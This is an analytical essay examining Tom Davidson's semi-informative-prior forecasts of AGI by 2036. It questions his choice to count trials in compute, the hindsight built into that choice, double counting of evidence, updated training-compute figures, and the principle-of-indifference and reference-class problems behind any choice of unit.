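| Estimates of how far the field has come towards AGI | None directly, though the even spread treats 2.7 of its 20 orders of magnitude as already covered |
| AI researchers' beliefs about when AGI will arrive | None |
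| Physical limits and theorems of computer science | None |

Davidson acknowledges this. In a footnote, he describes the claim that compute drives progress as "extending the stock of knowledge" available to the project, and he also makes concessions about the exchange rate and the biological anchors. None of the four models behind his 15% keeps entirely to his list, because one depends on the image-recognition study and the other three depend on biology.

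The two approaches also corroborate each other less than their similar results might suggest. Davidson thought this similarity made his findings more robust, but both approaches count increases in the same record on the same logarithmic scale, and both use the same forecasts of prices and spending. Their agreement suggests that the answer doesn't depend much on how one sets the first-trial probability. It isn't evidence that compute is the right thing to count, because both approaches assume that.

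### Could a forecaster in 1956 have chosen compute?

Davidson's isolated forecaster stops learning about AI in 1956. If that person would have thought of counting compute anyway, it matters less that Davidson cited later work. According to the summary published by Open Philanthropy, the biological anchors (the lifetime and evolution assumptions) would have been salient and natural in 1956, before anybody knew how much computation it takes to develop systems for various tasks.

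This has some merit, since people were comparing brains with computers by then. Alan Turing did so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he proposed the imitation game, a test in which a machine tries to pass as human in a written conversation. He cited estimates that the brain could store between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, and said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 to play the game well.

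But Turing was measuring storage, and he thought computers probably didn't need to be any faster. He saw programming as the main task and estimated it in researcher-years, guessing that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it.

The founders of the field held a similar view. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth gathering, which Davidson cites as evidence that the field aimed at AGI from the start. They granted that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but said the major obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that took full advantage of existing machines. Someone who went into isolation after reading the proposal would have been told by the people best placed to know that compute was not the main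 constraint.

The case for compute did appear well before deep learning succeeded. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that existing computers were far too weak to match a nervous system and that this shortage of computing power was distorting AI research. So a person could have reached this view without knowing about GPT-3. But Moravec was writing from within the field, twenty years after Dartmouth, and many of his colleagues disagreed. Sutton's essay also suggests that the idea met resistance. He called the lesson bitter because AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their systems and had been slow to accept that computation kept winning. If researchers resisted the idea for decades, an isolated forecaster could hardly have treated it as common sense.

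The figures are also more recent than the idea, since Carlsmith's and Cotra's estimates date from around 2020. A forecaster in 1956 might well have thought of comparing a machine with a human lifetime of brain activity, but would have had to guess the numbers and would probably have been off by several orders of magnitude.

Hindsight is most visible in Davidson's choice to count the compute used to develop the largest single system. In the 1950s, AI researchers mostly wrote their programs by hand, so the amount of computation used during development was a poor measure of how ambitious a program was. It became a natural measure once developers built systems by training them in one long and expensive computation. When Davidson introduces his notation for the first-trial probability, he describes a compute trial as a 1% increase in the compute used in "the largest training run to date". A forecaster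 counting compute in 1956 would more likely have counted the total available to researchers, or the speed of the best machine.

Hindsight can affect the other inputs too, and it doesn't always raise the forecast. Someone who knows that 64 years of work failed to produce AGI may choose a lower first-trial probability than a sensible observer would have chosen in 1956. But Davidson also considers the objection that an observer in 1956 might have given AI worse odds than he does, because it was then a new branch of computer science and might have been a passing fad. One could check for such biases by applying the method to the ambitious goals of an earlier period, with the unit fixed in advance. Davidson lists a similar test among his ideas for future research, based on what people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century.

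A forecaster in 1956 could have listed compute as a candidate unit, but probably would not have given it as much weight as researcher-years. In his central estimate, Davidson gives calendar years, researcher-years and compute an initial weight of 30% each, with the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. These weights are meant to apply before anyone has observed a failure, but he set them by intuition in 2021, after a decade of results from deep learning. The charge of hindsight is therefore largely fair for the weight on compute, though not for the idea of using compute as a unit.

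### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster can use what they have learned about AI to choose a prior, but it is a mistake to then use the same knowledge again to update that prior.

Suppose a forecaster thinks compute and calendar years are equally likely to be the right unit for estimating the chance of AGI by 2036. Compute gives Davidson's 15% and calendar years give 4%, so her forecast is the average, 9.5%.

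She then learns that AI systems have improved steadily as developers used more compute. She thinks this had an 80% chance of happening if compute is the right unit and a 20% chance if calendar years are. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence in the compute hypothesis rises from 50% to 80%, and her forecast becomes

0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 4% = 12.8%.

So far she has made no mistake. But suppose she publishes 12.8% as an outside-view prior and later adjusts it for what has happened in AI. She again considers the steady improvement of AI systems. On her original assumptions, the chance of seeing this was 67% if AGI arrives by 2036 and 48% if it doesn't, so the evidence favours early AGI by a factor of 1.4. She multiplies the odds behind her 12.8% by 1.4 and gets 17.0%.

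That cannot be right, since her two hypotheses give 15% and 4%, and no mixture of them can exceed 15%. The error is worse if the success of deep learning convinces her to adopt the compute unit outright, because she then starts from 15% and repeating the update takes her to 19.8%.

Apart from the 15% and the 4%, these numbers are invented. In the example, steady improvement is evidence about AGI only because it helps us choose between the units, so it adds nothing after the first update. In reality, the abilities of AI systems might be direct evidence of how close AGI is, in addition to showing that compute matters. To use that direct evidence, a forecaster has to ask how much more likely these abilities would be if AGI were near, given that compute has driven progress. People rarely separate the two kinds of evidence, because the models that impressed them are often the ones that convinced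 them about compute. For example, OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020 and GPT-3 a few months later.

Davidson expects readers to keep updating, and in an appendix he describes evidence that might move his forecast. He says the gap between existing systems and AGI should reduce the probability for the next few years. If one rules out AGI until the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. Expert surveys gave higher probabilities than his, so they would raise the estimate. The double count concerns only AI's recent progress, but a careless reader who updates on AI's recent record might err in either direction, depending on whether the progress or the remaining gap seems more striking.

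There is a similar risk with Cotra's draft report, which estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system and when that much might be affordable. Davidson says that readers who find it convincing should move towards its probabilities, which were slightly higher than his. But he had already taken several inputs from the same draft, including the past fall in the price of compute, the projected fall to 2036, the upper forecast for spending and the evolution figure. The average of his four compute models is 11% if the largest system of 2036 costs $100 million, and 20% if it costs $100 billion, which he based on the high end of Cotra's range. Cotra's draft contains much that Davidson's report doesn't, so moving towards its probabilities would only partly double-count the evidence, but the draft shouldn't be treated as an independent second opinion.

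Davidson warns against a related kind of double counting. He advises readers to favour calendar years when weighting the units if their yearly first-trial probability already allows for fast growth in researchers and compute. Otherwise the same growth would raise the forecast twice. He says he tried to avoid this when he chose his own figure. Forecasters also need to avoid counting their reasons for using compute twice.

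### Related criticisms

Davidson had four academics review the report: the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. In his reply to Hájek and Strasser, he discussed at length the assumption, common to every unit, that trials are independent. His general answer is that the inputs affect the results much more than the mathematical form does.

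This answer may be right, but it is no defence of counting compute. The inputs he holds fixed include the growth in researchers and compute by 2036, which determines how many trials lie ahead, and that input is the one in dispute.

Hanson's complaint about presentation is more relevant. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasts an ideal mathematical paper, whose abstract and introduction make the assumptions clear, with papers in which "key assumptions are scattered throughout the paper". The remark doesn't mention compute, but the second description fits the compute forecast fairly well. The executive summary lists 15% for compute beside 4% for calendar years. The claim that compute drives progress appears only in the sixth section, and footnotes contain the caveats that this claim goes beyond the project's permitted knowledge and that the exchange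 rate is not strictly allowed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who researches AI forecasting, argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people had stretched the phrase to cover many different methods, from comparison with similar past cases to extrapolation of trends, and had extended the original method's good reputation to the others without much justification. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method. This advice is useful for Davidson's estimates, because the 1/300 comes from comparison with similar past cases, whereas the move from 4% to 15% comes from extrapolating trends in price and spending, together with a claim about the effects of those trends. Davidson says in a footnote that his use of "outside view" slightly extends the standard meaning.

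In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of AI, attacked the use of biology to forecast AGI, mainly in Cotra's report. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain, or in evolution, is very weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, because engineers would not build it the way nature did, and the computation they need depends on what they know. He placed Moravec in a long line of people who had made forecasts this way, and thought the method had never worked.

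If Yudkowsky is right, three of Davidson's four compute models lose their basis, and only the rule based on the exchange rate survives. His criticism is stronger than the objection about units in one respect, because it implies that the anchors would be poor evidence even in a forecast that openly relied on a theory of AI. But it gives less reason to think that compute is the wrong thing to count.

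### Whether it is enough to state the assumption

The natural defence of Davidson is that he reasoned conditionally and said so. On this reading, he claims that if compute drives progress, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 15%. One can accept that claim while doubting that compute drives progress, just as an engineer can calculate how much weight a bridge would bear if its steel were sound without having tested the steel.

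This is a good answer to any charge that he assumed a theory of intelligence without saying so. Readers who reject the supposition can use the calendar-year result. His low-end estimate gives compute no weight, and he published a tool that lets readers choose their own weights.

The defence works less well for his overall estimate of 8%, which is not conditional on compute driving progress. To average the compute forecast with the others, he had to decide how much weight that supposition deserved. He found two considerations about equally persuasive. Counting compute involves more speculative reasoning, which should lower its weight, while forecasts that count researchers or compute use more information about the inputs to AI research, which should raise theirs. But extra information about an input improves a forecast only if the input matters, and the isolated forecaster cannot know whether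 it does. His 30% weight for compute therefore depends on an opinion about AI, even if a reasonable one.

The label is also often omitted. According to the summary that Open Philanthropy published, the framework uses only evidence about how long similar developments took in the past. That description fits the 4%, but the same summary gives 8% as the central estimate, and nearly a third of the weight behind that figure depends on a claim about compute that does not come from any historical comparison.

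It would be more accurate to call 4% the outside-view forecast and 15% the forecast after adding a particular assumption about AI. Keeping them separate can also prevent counting deep learning twice, since its success then counts only as a reason to believe the assumption.

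## How much of the higher probability comes from the unit

In 2021 Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researcher-years and 15% when he counted compute. The gap between 4% and 15% reflects more than the assumption that compute matters, because he also made several other changes. He added a second, much higher forecast of spending, brought in estimates from biology, moved the start date for some of the rules, and used a different probability distribution in one of his four models. A forecaster could reject most of these changes and still count compute.

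### Compute measured in ordinary years of research

Changing the unit does not by itself change the forecast. Davidson derived the forecasts for researcher-years and compute from the calendar-year one, so all three units can be converted into "ordinary years", meaning years of research in a field that grows at the typical 4.3%. For compute, the conversion uses X, the number of doublings of compute equivalent to one doubling of researcher-years. Every rule that starts from 1/300 then gives even odds of AGI after 299 ordinary years, and the units differ only in how many ordinary years a calendar year counts as.

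Researcher-years are the simpler case. He assumed that the number of AI researchers grows 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as about 2.5 ordinary ones. The 64 years to the end of 2020 become 159 and the sixteen years to 2036 become 40, which gives

40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8.0%.

The whole rise from 4% to 8% comes from AI research growing faster than research usually does. Assuming 3% growth would have lowered the forecast to 3.2%, and assuming 21% growth would have raised it to 11%.

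For compute, the number of ordinary years depends on X as well as growth. The table assumes the largest system of 2036 costs $100 million.

| What one counts | Ordinary years, 1956–2020 | Ordinary years, 2020–2036 | Published chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| Compute, X = 1 | 968 | 183 | 13% |
| Compute, X = 5 | 194 | 37 | 7.0% |
| Compute, X = 10 | 97 | 18 | 4.4% |

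Counting compute gives almost the same forecast as counting years when X is 10, the same forecast when X is about 10.6, and a lower one when X is higher. So the claim that computation produces intelligence enters the forecast mainly through X. Someone who believes it strongly will choose a low X and get 13%, while someone who thinks ideas matter far more than hardware can use the same unit, choose a high X and get about 4%. The image-recognition study behind the central value of 5 doesn't settle the choice of X, because it allows values from about 2.8 to 18, which give forecasts from about 9% down to 3%.

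Lowering X raises the forecast, but the gain is limited because a lower X also makes past failures count for more. With X = 1, the field has gone through the equivalent of 968 ordinary years without producing AGI. The forecast then cannot exceed about 16% if spending reaches $100 million, or 26% if it reaches $100 billion, however easy AGI seemed in 1956.

The unit matters most to people who start out thinking AGI is very hard. With a first-trial probability of 1/3000, switching from calendar years to compute with X = 1 raises the forecast from 0.5% to 4.4%. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the same switch raises it only from 12% to 16%, and switching to compute with X = 10 lowers it to 11%. Davidson remarks that fast growth in compute can overcome even extreme initial scepticism, which is true when X is low. With 1/3000 and X = 10, the conservative forecast is only 0.6%.

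### The spending forecast

With X = 5, increasing the assumed cost of the largest system of 2036 from $100 million to $100 billion raises the forecast from 7.0% to 13%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds a little under two percentage points. (The heading of the second table in the published report mistakenly reads "$100 million", but its figures are for $100 billion.)

Raising assumed spending from $100 million to $100 billion therefore adds about twice as much to the probability as switching from years to compute did. Davidson called $100 million conservative because spending on the largest training runs had risen more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. A forecaster could reach that judgment by extrapolating from measured spending, without any view about intelligence. The $100 billion figure is harder to defend this way because it assumes that earlier systems succeed.

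He averages the two cases to get 9.5%, which he rounds to 10%. This forecast comes from counting compute, without relying on biology.

### Biology, start dates and the ceiling

The other five or so points come from the three models he averaged with this one. Averaged over the two spending forecasts, the lifetime rule gives 12%, the evolution rule 18% and the even spread 22%. (The same table puts the rule with X = 5 at 11%, not 9.5%, probably because of how he rounded.)

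Most of this extra probability does not come from the amounts of compute that biology suggests. The evolution rule gives a high forecast because its start date is late. If it kept even odds at 10^41 FLOP but counted from 1956 like the other rules, it would give only about 6% with the low spending forecast and 11% with the high one, slightly less than the exchange-rate rule.

Davidson says the late start raises the probability from about 12% to 17%. He seems to have held the first-trial probability fixed, since the formula then gives about 11% for the earlier start. That comparison is also reasonable, but it understates how much the start date matters to someone who accepts the evolution hypothesis as stated.

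The comparison between units is also uneven because their start dates differ. The 15% for compute gives half its weight to a late start, whereas the 4% for calendar years and the 8% for researcher-years both count from 1956. Davidson explains in a footnote that he finds the debugging hypothesis plausible if compute is an important driver of progress, and that he gave late starts much less weight for the other units. Moving the start to 2000 would raise his researcher-year forecast to 10% but barely change the calendar-year one.

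The even spread's 15 to 29%, by contrast, depends mainly on the ceiling, the belief in an 80% chance of AGI by the time developers use as much compute as evolution did. Spreading the same 80% over all the orders of magnitude since 1956, instead of only those above 10^21 FLOP, lowers the forecast only to about 13 to 24%, because under this model each failure shifts probability to the remaining orders.

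These choices also affect how much the number of virtual successes matters. For calendar years, using 0.5 instead of 1 made little difference. For researcher-years it lowers the central forecast from 7.9% to 5.8%, and for compute counted from 1956 it lowers it from 12% to 9.2%. With half the weight on a late start, the compute forecast falls only from 15% to 14%, because there are fewer failures to count. After allowing for this, Davidson lists 13% as his central estimate for compute in one summary table, though the executive summary and the conclusion still give 15%.

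### Which parts the objection reaches

The figures below show the effect of adding these changes to the calendar-year forecast one at a time. They come from the one-line formula, so they differ slightly from the published figures. Adding the changes in a different order would slightly alter how much of the rise each one accounts for.

| Change, keeping those above it | Forecast | Points added | What the change depends on |
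|---|---|---|---|
| Count calendar years | 4.2% | | The record of ambitious research projects |
| Count compute, with X = 5 and $100 million | 6.9% | 2.7 | Growth in compute, and X |
| Give equal weight to $100 billion | 9.6% | 2.7 | A forecast of spending |
| Average in the lifetime and evolution rules, both from 1956 | 9.9% | 0.3 | Computation in brains and in evolution |
| Start the evolution rule at 10^21 FLOP | 13.0% | 3.1 | The debugging hypothesis |
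| Average in the even spread | 15.1% | 2.1 | The belief that AGI very probably needs no more compute than evolution used |

The objection applies fully to the last three rows, which account for half of the rise. They depend on claims about how much compute AGI needs, a kind of evidence Davidson had excluded. None of them follows from the decision to count trials in compute.

The first 5.4 points depend on both the growth in compute and a judgment about how much that growth should count. We can know without a theory of intelligence that compute became vastly cheaper between 1956 and 2020, and that developers were spending more on it. But those facts affect the probability of AGI only once someone decides how much a doubling of compute should count, and the value of X is based on the achievements of AI research. The first two steps together add about 2 points instead of 5.4 if X is 10, and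 nearly 13 if X is 1.

The researcher-year forecast, which involves no claim about compute, is already 8%. For a critic who accepts that a faster-growing field deserves a higher forecast, switching to compute with X = 5 therefore adds less than two percentage points. Someone who accepts only calendar years will reject the whole increase, but that objection applies to any research input, not just compute.

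### The calculation with newer figures

Training compute has grown much faster than in the conservative forecast. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and still listed it as the largest known training run in July 2026. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23. The record rose by about 3.2 orders of magnitude in five years, close to the 3.34 that the conservative forecast spread over sixteen years.

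The estimate for Grok 4 is rough because, according to Epoch AI, it rests largely on public statements from xAI, which are often vague. Epoch AI also marks several of its figures for other companies' models as speculative, so a larger run may have gone unnoticed. This matters little for the count of past failures, because a threefold error in either direction would move each forecast below by less than one percentage point.

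Training Grok 4 also cost nearly five times the $100 million that the conservative case assigned to 2036, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*, a news report on Epoch AI's estimates. If the cost estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-3 are both right, a dollar bought about sixteen times as much training compute for Grok 4 as for GPT-3. The forecast of a hundredfold fall in price over sixteen years implied only about a fourfold fall by the time Grok 4 was trained. The two estimates may not use the same accounting, so this comparison is rough.

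One can now rerun the formula from the end of 2025, assuming that no system had met the definition of AGI by then. With X = 5, B is 27.3 as before and F rises from 17.7 to 20.9. If the record rises by three more orders of magnitude by 2036, the chance of AGI is

3/(27.3 + 20.9 + 3) = 5.9%,

and if it rises by six it is 11.1%. The other rules need the same two changes.

| Rule | Three more orders by 2036 | Six more orders by 2036 |
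|---|---|---|
| Compute, X = 1 | 10.2% | 18.5% |
| Compute, X = 5 | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Compute, X = 10 | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Lifetime, start in 1956 | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Evolution, start at 10^21 FLOP | 10.5% | 18.9% |
| Even spread, 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP | 15.5% | 31.1% |

The calendar-year rule gives 2.9% for the same eleven years, and the researcher-year rule gives 5.5% if researchers keep growing at 11%. So the compute rule, with X = 5 and three more orders of magnitude of compute, now gives nearly the same probability as the researcher-year rule.

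An increase of three orders of magnitude is easier to believe than one of six. It would raise the record to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, close to the aggressive forecast of 2021. A run of that size would cost a little over $1 billion in 2036 if prices keep falling as fast as they seem to have fallen since GPT-3, or about $20 billion at the slower pace assumed in 2021. A run six orders above the current record would cost more than $1 trillion even with the faster fall in prices.

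Evidence on hardware also fits three orders better than six. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, capacity would grow by three orders of magnitude in under six years and by six in nearly twelve. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects that one Microsoft site in Wisconsin could do more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs each month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that site could do more than 10^28 FLOP in three months, over twenty times the estimate for Grok 4.

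However, developers may choose not to use such a site for a single run. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, which cannot keep lengthening indefinitely, and says that overall growth could slow after 2027. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 did not follow this trend, which would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training). The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since asked forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. That threshold is only twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

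The newer figures change the forecast mostly through future compute. When X is 5, the failures to build AGI since 2020 barely lower the chance of success in the next order of magnitude of compute. Under the even spread, they raise that chance only from about 4.5% to 5.2%. Both changes are small, so AGI's absence since 2021 does little to settle the matter for someone who disagreed with the 15% then.

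In Davidson's own check, ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowers the forecast from 8.0% to 4.6%. Most of that drop comes from the shorter wait, not from the five years of failure. Under the calendar-year rule, the forecast falls from 4.2% to 2.9% because eleven years remain instead of sixteen. With a full sixteen years from the end of 2025, the same rule again gives 4.2%.

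## The reply that every unit carries assumptions

The argument so far has treated the calendar-year forecast of 4% as the one that doesn't depend on a theory of AI. A defender of compute can deny this. Anyone who counts trials has to decide how much weight to give each period of history, and weighting every year equally is one such decision. If the critic's unit also depends on a view about what produces progress, the critic can hardly reject compute for that reason.

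Priors over calendar years do carry assumptions, and one can work out exactly what they are. It is much less clear that this answers the objection to compute-based priors.

### What counting years takes for granted

Suppose compute grows by the same percentage every year. Each year then contains the same number of 1% increases, k. After n years of failure a compute forecaster has counted kn failed trials, and the next m years will bring km more. If the prior gives even odds of AGI after M trials, the chance of success within those m years is

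km/(M + kn + km) = m/(M/k + n + m).

The right-hand side is the calendar-year formula with M/k in place of 299. So a forecaster who counts compute and expects steady growth makes the same predictions as one who counts years and expects even odds of AGI after M/k years.

On Davidson's own figures, a compute rule and a calendar-year rule can give nearly the same forecast. Record compute rose by 17.7 orders of magnitude in the 64 years to 2020, an average of 0.277 a year. With X = 5, his compute rule gives even odds of AGI after 27.3 orders, which would take 99 years at that pace. His central compute rule is therefore roughly a calendar-year rule with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the top of the range he allowed for calendar years. If compute had kept its average pace until 2036, both rules would have given 8.9%. His compute forecasts of 6.9% and 12.4% differ from this only because one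 spending assumption slows compute growth to 0.21 orders a year and the other speeds it up to 0.40.

Counting years also amounts to assuming that the inputs to AI keep growing at the rate typical of the reference class. The 1/300 came from research projects whose resources were mostly growing, so applying it to AI year by year makes sense if AI's resources are growing in the usual way. Davidson relied on this when he converted years into researcher-years.

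This assumption is easy to miss over six decades, but it produces absurd results over longer periods. Davidson considered starting the count in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work. If every year counts equally, the forecast for 2036 drops to about 0.2% for any first-trial probability in his range. As Epoch AI points out, a constant yearly chance would also make AGI as likely in any year of antiquity as it is now. Davidson called the 0.2% misleading and gave earlier years less weight, in proportion to world population, economic growth or the growth of French output per person (a rough measure of technological progress). This reduced the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 to between 139 and 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast rose to around 3%.

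Few people would object to that correction, but it replaces calendar years with a measure of how much was going on in each year. A critic who accepts it for ancient Rome needs a reason to reject it for 1956 to 2020.

Something similar happens in the far future. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting calendar years leaves only a 3% chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort. Davidson also calculated this chance using researcher-years, with the number of researchers growing at the typical 4.3% a year until 2100 and then staying constant, and got 51%. The two methods agree until 2100, but after that a workforce of fixed size takes longer and longer to add another 1% to its total researcher-years. As a result, the 10,000 years count as fewer than 300 years at the typical growth rate. Counting every year in full would mean assuming that the workforce keeps growing at 4.3%,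 and it would then outnumber the atoms in the observable universe in less than 5,000 years.

The critic can reasonably answer that a forecaster who knows nothing about the growth of AI research can do no better than guess that it is typical, and that treating a case as typical of its class is what an outside view does. This defends using calendar years for someone who has no information about inputs, but Davidson's isolated forecaster receives yearly messages that include the number of researchers. Once those messages show growth of 11% a year, a forecaster who keeps counting calendar years is ignoring evidence that the rules of the exercise allow.

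### Three ways to count researchers

Even researcher-years can be counted in several ways that reflect different views about diminishing returns, though almost everyone agrees that research needs researchers. Davidson modelled three of the ways. The last column of the table below, calculated from his formula, gives the highest forecast for 2036 that each version allows, even to someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would be very easy. It assumes that the field began with ten researchers and grew by 11% a year.

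| A trial is | View of diminishing returns | Trials per year in a steadily growing field | Highest possible forecast for 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each researcher-year | None: the millionth researcher-year is worth as much as the first | Grow exponentially | 81% |
| Each 1% increase in the number of researchers within a year | Extra people add less and less within a year, but every year starts afresh | Rise in a straight line | 30% |
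| Each 1% increase in the running total of researcher-years | Extra people add less and less, and so does work that follows a lot of earlier work | Constant | 20% |

If each researcher-year is a trial, further failure eventually stops lowering the estimated chance of success. In a field that grows by a fraction g each year, next year's trials are g times all those to date. Once the failures greatly outnumber the trials at which the prior gave even odds, the chance of success next year settles at g/(1 + g), or 9.9% with growth of 11%. It is the same after a thousand years of failure as after a million, which Davidson found unreasonable. He also disliked that the forecast concentrates probability around a particular date, such as fifty years into the effort rather than thirty or seventy. Using this unit with Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, he got a 71% chance of AGI by 2036, compared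 with 20% for calendar years.

He preferred to count increases in the running total, because that version follows from the growth equation he borrowed from Jones if φ is below 1. Counting each researcher-year would fit the equation only if φ were 1, or if equal absolute gains in technology were equally likely to produce AGI. Counting increases within a year has no simple connection with the equation, though he thought the results plausible.

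Ten people working for ten years add as much to the running total as a hundred people working for one, so using it implies that elapsed time doesn't matter. Counting calendar years implies that only elapsed time matters. Most people who have worked on a hard problem would probably put the truth somewhere in between, because some steps can't start until others have finished.

So even counting people requires taking a position on whether research gets harder as a field matures. The evidence on that question is at least independent of AI, because it comes from the twentieth-century record of research as a whole.

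Davidson mentions a subtler problem with all three versions. People join a field when it is doing well, so fast recent growth is evidence of impressive progress, and none of his researcher-year models accounts for this. The isolated forecaster could therefore learn something about AI's achievements from the yearly head count. If the number of researchers jumped by a fifth, an alert forecaster would infer that something had probably worked. Spending on compute is probably stronger evidence of progress, because investors seldom put millions of dollars into a single system without encouraging results.

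### Equal amounts or equal ratios

The choice of scale can matter more than the choice of unit. Suppose the record for compute rises 2,000-fold by 2036, which is close to Davidson's conservative case. If every single FLOP is a trial and the record so far is n, Laplace's rule gives a chance of AGI of

1999n/(1 + n + 1999n), or about 1 − 1/2,000.

Laplace's rule gives a 99.95% probability of AGI if trials are equal increases in compute. If each trial is instead a 1% increase, the same rise in compute contains 764 trials, compared with roughly 4,100 failures since 1956. Laplace's rule then gives 15.7%, and Davidson's rule with X = 5 gives 6.8%. An intermediate choice, counting equal increases in the square root of compute, gives 97.8% under Laplace's rule.

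All of these calculations measure the record of failure and the forecast of growth in compute. Switching from calendar years to compute with X = 5 and conservative spending raised the forecast by less than three points. Changing the scale moves it by more than eighty points, even with Laplace's rule throughout. A different scale could also lower the forecast, since a forecaster who counts single FLOP and starts with a very large median gets a figure close to zero.

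A forecaster who uses time must also choose a scale. They could count each 1% increase in the years elapsed since 1956 as one trial, so that the second year of research would matter as much as the whole period from 1988 to 2020. Laplace's rule would then give about 5% for 2036 instead of 20%. Counting increases in the running total of researcher-years gives roughly the same result if the number of researchers never changes.

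When inputs grow exponentially, counting each year equally amounts to counting inputs on a logarithmic scale. This weakens one part of the objection to compute. A critic who counts years equally, and admits that they stand in for growing effort, has already accepted that each doubling of effort should count the same. The critic can still dispute the choice of compute and the exchange rate, but has little ground for disputing the logarithmic scale.

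### Why ignorance cannot choose the unit

This is an instance of an old puzzle in the philosophy of probability about the principle of indifference, the rule that someone who knows nothing relevant should treat all the possibilities equally. What counts as equal treatment depends on how one describes the possibilities.

In *Calcul des probabilités* (1889), the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Picking the chord's two ends at random on the circle gives 1/3. Picking a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at a right angle to the radius gives 1/2. Picking the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc gives 1/4. Each method spreads probability evenly over a different set of cases, and the phrase "random chord" doesn't specify which set to use.

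Bas van Fraassen's example in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) is closer to the problem of units. A factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. Someone who treats all lengths as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube has an edge of 1 cm or less. Treating all face areas as equally likely gives 1/4, because the faces can be up to 4 square centimetres, and treating all volumes as equally likely gives 1/8. Van Fraassen took such cases to show that ignorance alone does not yield probabilities. An isolated forecaster who claims to know nothing about what drives AI, and therefore treats all years alike, makes the same kind of choice as the person who treats all lengths alike.

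The physicist E. T. Jaynes was more hopeful. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) he argued that what a problem leaves out is also information. Bertrand didn't give the size or position of the circle, so the right answer shouldn't change if the circle is slightly larger or in a different place. Only 1/2 meets this requirement. Jaynes reported that the results of dropping straws onto a circle drawn on the floor agreed with this answer.

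When nobody knows the typical size of a positive quantity, the same style of reasoning supports giving equal probability to equal ratios, which means spreading probability evenly on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the cubes have edges between 0.5 cm and 2 cm. On a logarithmic scale, 1 cm is halfway between these limits, so the chance of an edge of 1 cm or less is 1/2. The faces range from 0.25 to 4 square centimetres and the volumes from 0.125 to 8 cubic centimetres, and using a logarithmic scale for either also gives 1/2. The results agree because length, area and volume are powers of one another.

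This gives Davidson's percentages some support that doesn't depend on the economics of research. It also explains why he could ignore the exponent in his model, which treats technology as a power of compute. Any power of compute leads to the same forecast when counted in percentages.

Yet Jaynes's method needs a lower limit. If the smallest edge is 0.25 cm instead of 0.5 cm, the chance of an edge of 1 cm or less rises to 2/3. The compute forecast has the same problem, because it depends on where one starts counting. By Davidson's estimate, starting the evolution rule at 10^21 FLOP instead of in 1956 raised its result from about 12% to about 17%. The method also gives no basis for choosing between compute and researcher-years. If both had always grown at constant rates, each would be a power of the other, and a logarithmic count of either would give the same forecast after conversion. But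 the conversion needs an exchange rate, X, which symmetry cannot supply.

John Norton drew a more radical conclusion in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), keeping the principle of indifference but rejecting the idea that probabilities can represent complete ignorance. Someone with no reason to prefer any description should be equally ignorant about "the edge is at most 1 cm" and "the edge is more than 1 cm", however they subdivide the possibilities. Probabilities can't behave like this because they have to add up. If three mutually exclusive outcomes each have probability p, their combined probability is 3p, so a person who is ignorant about each outcome would have to be better informed about whether one of them occurs. Norton proposed giving the same neutral value to every claim that is neither certain nor impossible.

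If he is right, a forecaster who knows nothing should give no probability of AGI by 2036, and anyone who gives one has used some information. Davidson would probably not object, since he called his prior semi-informative. He wrote that the project had made him less trusting of priors that appeal to simplicity or symmetry, and he recommended grounding a prior in a broad reference class instead.

### Reference classes and artificial units

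Reference classes have a similar problem, because every case belongs to many of them. A fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs with fifty-year-olds, with smokers and with marathon runners, and their death rates differ. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this affects every leading interpretation of probability, not only the view that probabilities are frequencies. His argument therefore applies to Davidson, who says that his probabilities are reasonable degrees of belief rather than objective chances. That makes them easier to interpret but doesn't settle which class to use. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes the same objection to a proposal that doctors should treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. He says the hard part is deciding which objective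 considerations matter.

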